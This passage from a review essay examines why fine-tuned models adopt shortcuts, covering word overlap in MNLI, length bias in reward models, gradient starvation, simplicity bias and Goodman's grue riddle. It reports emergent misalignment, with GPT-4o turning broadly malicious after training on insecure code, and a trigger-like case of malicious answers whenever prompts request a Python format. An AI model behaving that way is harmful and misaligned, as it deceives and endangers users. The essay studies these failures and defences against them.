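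Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, whose method removed emergent misalignment by blocking changes along one direction, found the unwanted persona at the opposite end of the sum, in the largest term. The two findings could both hold if a term's size reflects how consistent the pattern is in the training data. The persona was the same throughout the insecure code, whereas in natural data the shortcut may be less regular than the task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, another 2026 study, found that the main direction in which fine-tuning changed a model's activations pointed mostly to features incidental to the task. For MNLI, this direction accounted for 79 percent of the variation in an early layer and 33 percent in a later one. A trainer therefore can't assume that the shortcut is in the largest terms or the smallest.

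Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations instead. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the trainer first compares the activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and a person or another model then reads examples to decide which directions of change represent the unwanted concept. During a second round of fine-tuning, each activation *h* becomes

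*h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*,

where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the concept. Training then has to find a way of doing the task that doesn't depend on them.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the model may need the concept for legitimate purposes. Their method leaves the concept in the activations and only stops fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. They compared the methods on insecure code.

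| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Blocking new reliance, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Blocking the direction worked less well when it came from comparing labelled aligned and misaligned answers. Misalignment rose from 0.6 percent after one pass through the data to 3.3 percent after two, apparently because the model learned to produce the same behaviour through other directions.

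They also tried their method on financial advice from Reddit in which 70 percent of the documents leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised a small model's probability of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, while fine-tuning with blocking raised it only to 0.40. Both methods also lowered the quality of the model's financial advice, from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with blocking.

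Concept ablation and blocking show that a model can learn a task with less of the unwanted concept. But both methods retrain the model on the task, and it may learn what it needs during that retraining, so they are not evidence that the intended concept was already available in any of the three senses.

For entailment, the three senses seem to apply to different things. Before fine-tuning, probes find subjects and objects in BERT, and RoBERTa's behaviour shows some ability to use such information. A new last layer on fine-tuned BERT recovers a judgement of entailment that the model mostly learned from MNLI. Pretraining therefore probably made available the grammar that entailment depends on, more than the concept of entailment itself.

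## Why the shortcut wins: the explanations compared

If models have the information they need and often keep it through fine-tuning, something else must determine which property controls their answers. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The training loss may not penalise the shortcut. Gradient descent may favour whichever feature the model represents more strongly. The shortcut may predict imperfect labels better than the intended concept does. Or pretraining may already have linked the cue to the task. More than one explanation can be true of the same model, but they call for different remedies.

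### A loss that doesn't penalise the shortcut

When the training data are ambiguous, a model can reach zero loss with either the intended concept or the shortcut. This was true of the grammar tests without counterexamples, the contests between text features, and the tagged search questions. The ambiguity explains how a model can learn the shortcut, but not why it prefers the shortcut, or why RoBERTa-base chose the linguistic rule more often than models with less pretraining.

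MNLI contains counterexamples, so its loss penalises relying on word overlap, but only slightly. If a model gave "entailment" a probability of 99 percent on all 261 pairs that contradict the heuristic, each pair would have a loss of at least 4.6 nats, but together they would add only about 0.003 to the average loss over 393,000 pairs. By contrast, a reward model that relied only on length would make many errors on WebGPT, so a missing penalty can't explain length bias there.

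### Why a stronger feature gets more weight

A small calculation shows how gradient descent can choose between two rules that fit equally well. Let the intended concept *t* and the shortcut *s* be +1 or −1, and suppose both always equal the label *y*. The model represents the intended concept at scale 1 and the shortcut at scale 3, and a linear classifier computes

*f* = *w*ₜ*t* + 3*w*ₛ*s*.

The margin is *m* = *yf*, which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ). With learning rate *η*, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

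Δ*w*ₜ = *ησ*(−*m*) and Δ*w*ₛ = 3*ησ*(−*m*).

If both weights start at zero, the shortcut's weight is always three times the intended concept's. Its activation is also three times as large, so their contributions to the output are in the ratio 9 to 1. When the margin reaches 5, the shortcut contributes 4.5 and the intended concept 0.5. On a conflict example, the two contributions have opposite signs, so the net output is 4 in favor of the wrong label, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 98 percent.

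With enough training, gradient descent on data like these approaches the maximum-margin classifier. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) credits this result to earlier work. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Here its weights are 0.3 for the shortcut and 0.1 for the intended concept, so the sum of their squares is 0.1. Using the intended concept alone would take a weight of 1, which makes the sum 1, ten times as large.

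The probes in the feature contests behaved much like this classifier. Fine-tuning matched it less closely, perhaps because it also changes the activations. Hermann and colleagues found relatively little bias in linear networks, but this doesn't contradict the calculation, because their features predicted the label at most 90 percent of the time. The two classes then overlap, and a linear classifier has a single best solution whatever the scale of its inputs. In the calculation above, many combinations of weights can bring the loss towards zero, so the solution reached depends on the path of training.

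### Counterexamples and the time it takes to use them

Now add counterexamples from both conflict cells, some with only the intended property and some with only the shortcut. Their margin is *w*ₜ − 3*w*ₛ, so the maximum-margin classifier must satisfy

*w*ₜ + 3*w*ₛ ≥ 1 and *w*ₜ − 3*w*ₛ ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives *w*ₜ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are *w*ₜ = 1 and *w*ₛ = 0. The maximum-margin classifier therefore does not use the shortcut, however rare the counterexamples are.

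Gradient descent may not remove the shortcut in any practical amount of time. Early in training, all examples have about the same influence, so if a share *p* of them fits the shortcut, the net push on the shortcut's weight is proportional to 2*p* − 1. Later, the gradients become very small, so removing that weight is slow. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the shortcut's contribution relative to the intended concept's shrinks only as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. It shrinks more slowly when *p* is higher.

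In the example, the shortcut's contribution eventually settles near ½ ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], or about 2.3 with 1 percent counterexamples, while the intended concept's contribution grows roughly as ln *t*. Once the intended concept contributes more than the shortcut, the classifier gets every training example right. But reducing the shortcut's share to a tenth of the total contribution takes roughly 100 million times as long as reaching that point. Until then, the shortcut can still determine the classifier's answer on a new example in which the intended concept is only weakly present.

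Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in image classifiers by duplicating the training images that fit the shortcut until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact copies don't change the maximum-margin classifier, but the networks still relied more on the shortcut. The effect may also help explain why BERT-base kept improving on HANS after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports a similar benefit from longer training.

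Even unlimited training may not remove a shortcut when a model can fit the counterexamples in some other way. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input always gave the correct label, a second was a shortcut, ten times as large and right 90 percent of the time, and the rest were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about a billionth, but accuracy was below 40 percent on a test where the shortcut was right only 10 percent of the time. The classifier had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the counterexamples using their noise inputs.

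Puli and colleagues blame the preference for wide margins. They propose losses that stop rewarding a larger margin beyond a set point, and report less shortcut learning on several image and language tasks. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that this preference isn't the only cause. They analysed linear networks trained with squared loss, which penalises outputs that are too large as well as too small. Their data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from zero, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

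*π* / (*v* + *π*),

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data and *v* is the average variance within clusters. When *v* is 0.1, a cluster with 95 percent of the data gets a weight of 0.90 and one with 5 percent gets 0.33. When *v* is 0.001, both weights are close to 1. Variation within the groups can therefore favour the shortcut even when the loss doesn't reward wide margins.

### Gradient starvation

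In the calculation with two features, the shortcut also slows the learning of the intended concept, because examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly by a wide margin produce only small updates. When the intended concept's weight reaches 0.5, the margin is 5 and the factor *σ*(−*m*) in its update is 0.007. If the intended concept were the only feature, the margin at the same weight would be 0.5 and the factor would be 0.38, more than 50 times as large.

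*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a version that depends on how often each feature occurs. If one feature occurs in every example of a class and another occurs only in some, the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two weakly linked features of unequal strength, in a binary task trained with cross-entropy loss. The proof assumes a very wide network whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights. In one demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both inputs. After a slight shift in the data made a straight boundary possible, the network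 used only one input. Longer training, a different optimiser and common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary, but penalising large outputs did.

Starvation can't fully explain why pretrained models adopt shortcuts. In its strongest form, it would leave the intended concept unlearned, but Izmailov and colleagues recovered much of that concept by retraining only the last layer. Pretraining can supply a feature before the shortcut can starve it. But the last layer still has to learn how much weight to give each feature, and starvation can affect that step.

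### Simplicity bias and the evidence against a universal preference

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit data with simple functions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this precise by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In their synthetic data, all the features predicted the label perfectly. One feature separated the classes at a single threshold, while each of the others needed several because the two classes alternated along it.

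The networks used only the simplest feature. Shuffling the values of all the complex features left the predictions intact, while shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance, even with 249 complex features and one simple one. When images showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle and both indicated the class, the networks again relied entirely on the simpler feature, the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95 percent accuracy.

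Shah, Tamuly and colleagues then made the simple feature predict only 95 percent of the labels, while the complex features still predicted all of them. The networks kept using the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on new data, although they had reached 100 percent when the simple feature was absent.

These experiments used small synthetic tasks and images, not pretrained language models. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work relied on partly artificial data because it lacked a general definition of a feature. Counting the pieces in a boundary for "entailment" would be even harder.

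The preference also depends on the network. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews evidence that networks with random weights and the common ReLU activation strongly favour simple functions, but describes unusual activation functions and settings for which this bias disappears. *Neural Redshift* (2024) likewise studies the bias as a property of network architectures, separate from gradient descent. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for better activation functions and found some that favour more complex functions and work better on several kinds of task, including cases of shortcut learning. On image tasks, the best activation functions they found were nearly identical to the standard ones.

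Language models don't always choose the rule a person would call simple either. Most models in the grammar tests ignored sentence length, and GPT-4o learned something like malice from insecure code. "Simple" must therefore mean easy for a particular model to learn, given what it already represents. This is closer to what extractability measures, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' account of insecure code relies on it.

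### When the shortcut predicts the labels better

So far the intended concept has predicted the labels perfectly. Suppose instead that it matches 90 percent of yes-or-no labels and the shortcut matches 95 percent. In 1,000 examples, relying on the intended concept produces 100 errors and relying on the shortcut produces 50, so a model that can use only one of them is more accurate with the shortcut.

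The shortcut and the intended concept differ in accuracy only on examples where they conflict, because when they agree they are both right or both wrong. If their errors are independent within each label, there are 140 conflict examples, and the shortcut is right on 95 of them. A classifier that uses both properties should therefore follow the shortcut whenever they conflict, with 68 percent confidence. More data from the same source would only confirm this, and longer training wouldn't help.

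Many earlier accounts of shortcut learning assumed a milder version of the problem, according to both Puli and colleagues and Nagarajan and colleagues. In that version, the shortcut adds information that the intended concept lacks, so the best predictor uses both. The intended concept may not fully predict the labels because some labels are wrong, or because the model recognises the concept imperfectly. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but correcting labels won't fix a model's poor recognition.

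Imperfect recognition of entailment could help explain why BERT relies on word overlap in MNLI. Predicting entailment is correct for about 89 percent of the pairs where every hypothesis word is in the premise, whereas BERT is correct on about 84 percent of all pairs. If BERT recognizes entailment no more accurately on the overlap pairs than elsewhere, relying on overlap would reduce its training loss. No one seems to have measured how accurately BERT recognizes entailment on those pairs without using overlap.

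The length-balanced datasets of Singhal and colleagues offer a rough test of the explanation for reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced pairs was less accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer, so the quality it could detect may have predicted the raters' choices less well than length did. On Stack, the balanced model was slightly more accurate than that rule. Balancing also removed training data, so the comparison is inconclusive. The explanation applies more directly to agreement with the user, which raters themselves sometimes reward.

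### Cues that pretraining tied to the task

The last explanation is that a model already tends to use the cue before fine-tuning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) traces such tendencies to selection in the pretraining data, which can make otherwise unrelated properties occur together.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove a model's existing inclination to use a cue. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear model that starts with a nonzero weight on a cue. If the cue's value is zero in every fine-tuning example, the weight's gradient is also zero, so the weight never changes. When the fine-tuning data contain a different shortcut, the model ends up with both shortcuts. The paper's experiments on film and product recommendation are consistent with this. Under shifts such as data from a later period, a fine-tuned language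 model did worse than both the pretrained model and one trained from scratch. The argument is less certain for deep networks, where a change in shared layers can alter the effect of a cue that the fine-tuning data never contain.

Evidence from reward models is more direct. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favour different values, and traces the differences to the probabilities the underlying language models assign to words. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. This shows that a reward model can inherit preferences, but not that the preference for longer answers came from pretraining.

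An association learned in pretraining is also consistent with the results on the tagged search questions, where the meaning of the tag mattered. The evidence on word overlap is mixed. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on few examples created or strengthened RoBERTa-large's preference for overlap, but base GPT-3 favoured overlap without fine-tuning when its prompt contained ambiguous examples.

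Fine-tuning can weaken correlations that a model inherits from pretraining. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that image models lost much of an inherited correlation between gender and a facial attribute when that correlation was weaker in the fine-tuning data. The models kept most of the performance they gained from pretraining, and reweighting existing examples worked nearly as well as collecting new ones.

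### How the explanations fit the cases

The table sets the explanations against the main cases. "Undecided" means that the existing experiments can't tell whether the explanation applies.

| Case | The loss doesn't penalise the shortcut | The shortcut is stronger or easier to learn | The shortcut fits the labels better | Pretraining tied the cue to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap in MNLI | Nearly true, since counterexamples are very rare | Plausible, but no one has measured it for overlap in BERT | Undecided, because it depends on how well BERT recognises entailment | Undecided: RoBERTa and GPT-3 point in different directions |
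| Grammar tests without counterexamples | Yes | Likely | No, both rules fit perfectly | Undecided, though more pretraining weakened the surface preference |
| Contests between text features | Yes | Yes for probes, less clear for fine-tuning | No, both features fit perfectly | Undecided |
| Length in reward models | No, many pairs contradict it | Likely | Undecided | Undecided |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Undecided, because it depends on the raters | Undecided | Likely where raters reward agreement | Undecided |
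| Boxed answers after training on mathematics | Yes | Undecided | No, both rules earn the same reward | Undecided, though familiarity with a format seems to matter |
| Searching when a tag is present | Yes, without a penalty for needless searches | Doubtful, since equally regular tags had different effects | No, both rules fit the training questions | Likely, because the meaning of the tag mattered |
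| Broad misalignment from insecure code | Yes | Likely, since the examples share one direction of change | No, the narrow rule fits equally well | Partly: pretraining supplied the concept, but may not have tied it to code |

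## Whether learning human language favours the intended concept

Besides linking particular cues to particular tasks, pretraining on human writing may teach a model which properties people rely on when they generalise. The model might then interpret an ambiguous set of examples as a person would. Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction is relevant here because his answer to it depends on how people have used their words.

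### Green, grue and the record of past use

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined before some future time *t* was green. This seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined another predicate, "grue", which applies to a thing if either

- someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or
- no one examines it before *t* and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But an emerald first examined after *t* should be blue under the first hypothesis and green under the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility*, this is one instance of a general problem, like the many curves that pass through any finite number of points. Ambiguous training data have the same structure. The emeralds examined before *t* correspond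 to the training examples, and the later ones to the conflict examples.

"Grue" looks suspicious because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied with a matching predicate, "bleen", which covers blue things examined before *t* and green things not so examined. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time, because it means grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise.

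In 1960, Barker and Achinstein proposed another way to distinguish green from grue. They argued that a painter can represent green with one pigment but needs two for grue. Goodman answered that a painter could represent all grue things with a single pattern of cross-hatching, so the difference only reflects how people usually draw. The simplicity that networks prefer similarly depends on how they represent things.

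Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, people have projected (extended from examined cases to new ones) far more hypotheses with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good evidence, the one with the better-entrenched predicate overrides the other. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, adds that the winning hypothesis's other predicates must be at least as well entrenched as its rival's.

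| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projectible | The hypothesis has positive instances, no negative ones and cases still to examine, and better-entrenched hypotheses override all its rivals | All emeralds are green |
| Unprojectible | The hypothesis lacks positive instances, has a negative one, has no cases left to examine, or loses to a better-entrenched rival | All emeralds are grue |
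| Nonprojectible | The hypothesis and a rival both have positive instances, no negative ones and cases left, and nothing overrides either | See below |

*Distinguishing Rule- and Exemplar-Based Generalization in Learning Systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) gives an example that fits the last row. A learner sees objects with the invented names "dax" and "fep", which differ in both shape and colour, and then sees an object with the shape of a dax and the colour of a fep. People have long records of projecting both shape and colour, so if neither record is clearly better, Goodman's rule permits neither hypothesis. The learner should withhold judgement until there is more evidence.

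### The hopeful argument

Someone who expects pretraining to solve the problem could argue as follows:

1. Pretraining on human text gives a model human concepts.
2. Fine-tuning mostly selects among concepts the model already has.
3. Of those concepts, the intended one fits the training signal best.
4. Fine-tuning will therefore lead the model to use the intended concept.

Min and colleagues defended a version of this argument's second premise. Their missed-connection hypothesis holds that BERT has the syntactic information and only needs to connect it to entailment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reasoned similarly when they suggested that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

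In other proposals, developers choose the concept themselves. John Wentworth's "retarget the search" and Steve Byrnes's plan for reinforcement learning agents both involve finding a suitable concept inside a trained model and making it the goal. The model must have the right concept, but the training examples don't have to distinguish it from the alternatives. These proposals therefore avoid some of the problems with the argument above, if developers can identify the concept reliably.

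There is fairly good evidence that models acquire some human concepts. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, tested how three BERT-type models generalise a new property. They first fine-tuned the models to judge statements such as "a cat has fur", then tested them on properties absent from that training. The false statements were hard to reject because they named things similar to those that have the property, such as a horse in place of a zebra. The models' F1 scores were 0.78 or 0.79, compared with about 0.67 for answering "true" every time.

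Misra and colleagues then taught each model an invented fact, such as "a robin can dax", and measured how probable it found the same statement about other animals. For *n* animals, the score was

*G* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *P*(true | "animal *i* can dax").

The models extended the property more readily to other birds than to non-birds. Misra and colleagues included non-birds whose word vectors were close to those of the animals in the training statements, to make it less likely that the result reflected only word associations. The models had apparently learned to extend properties as people do, though the first round of fine-tuning may have strengthened this tendency by teaching them that related animals have much in common.

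Language models learn some other human concepts less reliably. Wilson and Frank's models did not extend a new verb's pattern to the passive as people did, and BERT handled agreement less well in nonsense sentences. A model may also have learned concepts that people lack. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner reviews research suggesting that deep networks detect features that are useful for prediction but that humans can't make sense of. His examples include images that look like nonsense to people. This evidence may not apply to language models, because an ordinary image classifier hasn't learned from human writing. But it shows that a network can make good predictions without using the same concepts as we do.

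The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning only selects among concepts the model already has. A few hundred examples with subject and object exchanged improved BERT's handling of other constructions, which looks like selection. But Izmailov and colleagues' results suggest that BERT learned much of how to judge entailment from MNLI itself.

The claim that the intended concept fits the training data better than the shortcut is false for ambiguous data, where both fit equally well. It may also be false for MNLI if BERT recognises entailment poorly, and for preference data if raters reward agreement.

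Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would also require that training finds the best-fitting concept. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks that kept using a simple feature even when more complex ones predicted the labels better. Those networks weren't pretrained, but McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, which is pretrained, on the same data, and the copies still reached very different solutions.

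### Wrong rules with ordinary names

The argument that learning human language favours the intended concept is strongest against rules like grue. For example, a model could judge entailment correctly for every sentence written before 2030 and reverse its answers for later ones. This rule fits all of today's training data, but people don't reason that way, so a model that has learned from their writing is unlikely to adopt it.

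But most of the shortcuts that researchers have found, unlike grue, are ordinary descriptions that people often use to generalise, such as "this answer is longer" and "these sentences use the same words". A longer journey usually costs more, and two documents with the same words often have the same source. "Longer" probably has a better record of past projection than "entails". Entrenchment can therefore exclude grue without excluding the shortcut, and can even favour the shortcut. In philosophy of science, *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) similarly argues that solving the specific case of grue does not solve the riddle in general.

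Human writing is also full of concepts that trainers don't want a model to act on. The malice that GPT-4o showed after fine-tuning on insecure code is as familiar from fiction as kindness is. The hopeful argument starts from the premise that models learn human concepts. Those concepts include malice, so the premise also helps explain GPT-4o's failure.

Grue-like rules are rare in the research, but this is weak evidence that models avoid them, because researchers usually test for shortcuts they can describe. There is also at least one partial exception. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, the resulting models behaved well on standard questions but often gave malicious answers when the prompt asked for a Python format. This behaviour has the same two-part form as grue, with the format of the prompt in place of the time. The exception is only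 partial because the training data contained examples of both parts, whereas the evidence about emeralds covers only one. Learning from human text evidently doesn't stop a model from adopting a two-part rule when the training data support it.

Goodman's rule would handle some of these cases better than the networks did. MNLI contains counterexamples to "every pair with complete word overlap is an entailment", so Goodman would reject that hypothesis without comparing entrenchment. Gradient descent minimises average error, so a network can learn a rule despite a few exceptions. In data without conflict examples, neither rule has counterexamples. If both predicates are also well entrenched, as with "Spanish" and "contains code", the hypotheses are nonprojectible, and a reasoner following Goodman would wait for more evidence before choosing between them.

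A classifier has to give an answer. It could come close to withholding one by assigning each label a probability of 50 percent on conflict examples, but ordinary training doesn't encourage this. In the earlier calculation with two features of unequal strength, the classifier assigned the wrong label a probability close to 100 percent on a conflict example, although its training data contained no evidence for one rule over the other.

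A developer could instead train several models and treat differences in their predictions as a warning that the data are ambiguous. This would have worked for lexical overlap in McCoy and colleagues' study, where the models' scores varied widely. But models that share an inductive bias can make the same mistake, so the method would have worked less well for the subsequence heuristic, which led all 100 models to the wrong answer most of the time.

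### Making entrenchment depend on the task

One reply is to judge a predicate by how well it has worked for a particular kind of question. "Longer" may be excellent for estimating costs but poor for deciding which of two answers is true. People already generalise selectively in this way. *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models* (2021) gives the example of extending a biological fact from robins to swans but a behavioural one from hawks to tigers.

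This would favour the intended concept in many cases, but the model has to recognise which task it is doing. Nothing in BERT's fine-tuning data indicated that the labels were about entailment. Meaningful label words and instructions can supply that information, and they often changed which feature GPT-3 used in Si and colleagues' experiments. Restricting the record to one task also doesn't always exclude the shortcut. For example, people often take an answer's length as a sign of thoroughness, sometimes correctly.

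Another approach relies on knowledge of what the outcome depends on. In 1975 Frank Jackson proposed a condition that Dorst explains using emeralds. A generalisation "all *F*s are *G*s" is not projectible if

- every *F* examined so far also has some property *H*, and
- we know that those *F*s would not have been *G* without *H*.

Let *F* be "emerald", *G* "grue" and *H* "examined before *t*". Examining an emerald doesn't change its colour, so an emerald examined before *t* would still have been green if no one had examined it by then. It would then not have been grue, so the grue hypothesis fails.

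The same condition can also exclude an ordinary shortcut. Suppose that every training pair with complete word overlap also keeps the subject and object in their original roles. Let *F* be "pair with complete overlap", *G* "entailment" and *H* "keeps the roles". Many of those pairs would not have been entailments if the subject and object had swapped roles, so Jackson's condition excludes the overlap rule, whereas entrenchment does not. But applying the condition here requires knowing that entailment depends on who did what to whom, which is part of the intended concept. A pretrained model may have that knowledge, but it must still connect it to the labels.

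More pretraining might make this connection easier. The amount of text changed preferences in the grammar tests, and larger models needed fewer counterexamples on HANS. But even Llama 2 70B preferred surface rules on average in the grammar tests. The improvements also don't show that entrenchment is the cause, because frequent use of a concept in text could make it easier to extract, and that alone might explain them. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to vary how often a concept had been useful for prediction during pretraining while keeping it equally easy to extract.

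Yamaguchi and colleagues' two-stage training experiment comes closest to testing this. More evidence for agreement with the subject in the first stage made GPT-2-small somewhat more likely to prefer that rule later, as entrenchment would suggest. But the benefit disappeared when the second stage used different codes for the same words. Goodman attached entrenchment to the class of things a predicate picks out, so another word for the same class should be equally entrenched. In these very small models, entrenchment seems to have depended on the particular codes used in the first stage.

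An instruction to sort passages by truth and ignore tone specifies which of two ordinary concepts the model should use. Entrenchment alone may be unable to settle that choice. Naming the intended concept worked even for lying in Qwen3.6-27B, though the benefit may depend on keeping the instruction in the prompt.

### Objections to entrenchment itself

Many philosophers have thought Goodman's solution too dependent on chance. People happen to have the word "green", and their long use of it doesn't seem to show that the next emerald will be green. Dorst traces part of the disagreement to the difference between asking how to tell acceptable inductions from unacceptable ones and asking why the acceptable ones deserve our trust. Goodman was mainly concerned with the first question. He thought a rule of induction needs no justification beyond its agreement with the inferences people accept after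 reflection, and that people may revise either the rule or the inferences to reach that agreement.

The difference between the questions matters in practice to a trainer. If we could show that models always adopt the better-entrenched predicate, a trainer could predict what a model will learn, but that might be length rather than the intended concept.

One response to the charge that our concepts are accidental is that evolution shaped which predicates seem natural to us. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses the idea that green things look alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. A language model did not evolve this way, and although it can pick up the results of human perception from text, its own starting preferences come from its architecture and training method.

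Past failures may also explain why no one uses words like "grue". If someone in 1990 had defined a similar predicate that switched from green to blue in 2000, its predictions about emeralds would have been wrong. This is a better reason than habit to prefer "green", although concluding that predicates with later dates will also fail requires another induction. The argument gives no reason to reject length, since predictions based on length have often succeeded.

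Dorst presses a deeper objection, which is that facts about entrenchment are no easier to know than facts about which classes matter in nature. He connects it with a paradox that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. We assume that by "plus" she has always meant addition, but her past answers equally fit "quus", defined as

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

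Someone asked for 68 plus 57 should say 125 if she meant addition by "plus" and 5 if she meant quus. She might reply that she was following a rule, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. But her past use of "count" is finite too, and a sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way.

Everything people correctly called green before *t* was also grue, so the record of use can't by itself establish which class they were projecting, which is a problem for entrenchment. Pretraining text is a much larger record of the same sort. It fits the ordinary meanings of its words, but also countless variants that differ in cases no one has written about, so a model needs suitable inductive biases to arrive at the human concept. The hopeful argument depends on the model already having that concept, but pretraining has to solve a version of Goodman's riddle to supply it.

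A model could also misunderstand an instruction, by taking "lying" to mean what people mean in every familiar case but something different elsewhere. This matters little when the alternative is sorting passages by tone, because people's ordinary use of the word already distinguishes lying from tone. It matters more where people's usage is unsettled, such as whether a chat model lies when it gives a true answer chosen to mislead.

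## Whether the fault lies with the model or with the training signal

When a fine-tuned model uses a shortcut, its developers can change the model or its training data. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues thought BERT's failures on HANS could come from its architecture, from too little evidence in MNLI, or from both, and they mainly blamed MNLI. Whether they were right depends on which one MNLI's labels support when word overlap and entailment disagree.

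### Three kinds of training signal

In a yes-or-no task, a rule based on the intended concept and a rule based on the shortcut give different answers only on conflict examples. Let *n*ₜ be the number of conflict examples in the training data whose labels match the intended concept, and *n*ₛ the number whose labels match the shortcut. The shortcut rule makes *n*ₜ errors on these examples and the intended rule makes *n*ₛ, so the intended rule's advantage in training is *n*ₜ − *n*ₛ.

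If this number is negative, the signal rewards the wrong thing. A model that adopts the shortcut has learned its task well, and the failure is the trainers'. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such cases structural failures. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, in which case the most accurate classifier for those photographs would have to use the ink.

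If no training examples make the shortcut and the intended concept give different answers, both rules fit the training data perfectly, and the training signal doesn't determine which one the model adopts. The model then fails only in the sense that it adopts a different rule from the one its trainers had in mind.

If the number is positive, the training signal favours the intended concept. A model that keeps the shortcut either makes avoidable training errors or memorises the exceptions, and in both cases it fails to adopt a rule that the data supported.

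In MNLI the number is positive but tiny, because so few pairs contradict the overlap heuristic.

Removing a shortcut can help show whether the training signal rewards it. If it does, the model's accuracy on ordinary test data should fall. BERT's accuracy did not fall when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-style pairs to its training, but misleading pairs are so rare in MNLI that a small loss would be hard to see. The reward model for Stack became less accurate when Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of answers. Some of its earlier accuracy probably came from length, though the balanced dataset was also smaller.

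### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues focus mainly on cases where good and bad models score about the same on the ordinary test. They call a training pipeline (the model, data and training procedure together) underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The definition covers both ambiguous data and data like MNLI, where counterexamples exist but hardly affect the average score.

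They took five copies of BERT-large whose pretraining differed only in the random seed and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. On one of the two ordinary test sets, all 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent. Their scores on most challenge sets varied much more. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped avoid the shortcut. HANS scores also differed systematically between the five pretrained copies. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models couldn't have shown this, because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

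The same was true of a task in which the model decides whom a pronoun refers to. The models' accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 percent, but the correlation between each model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A model could be accurate without strong gender associations, but the training did not reliably prevent them.

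D'Amour and colleagues treat such variation as a sign that the failure isn't structural, since a signal that rewards a shortcut should push every model towards it. But consistent failure doesn't show that the failure is structural, because models that share a strong preference can all fail the same way on ambiguous data, as happened with most surface rules in the grammar tests.

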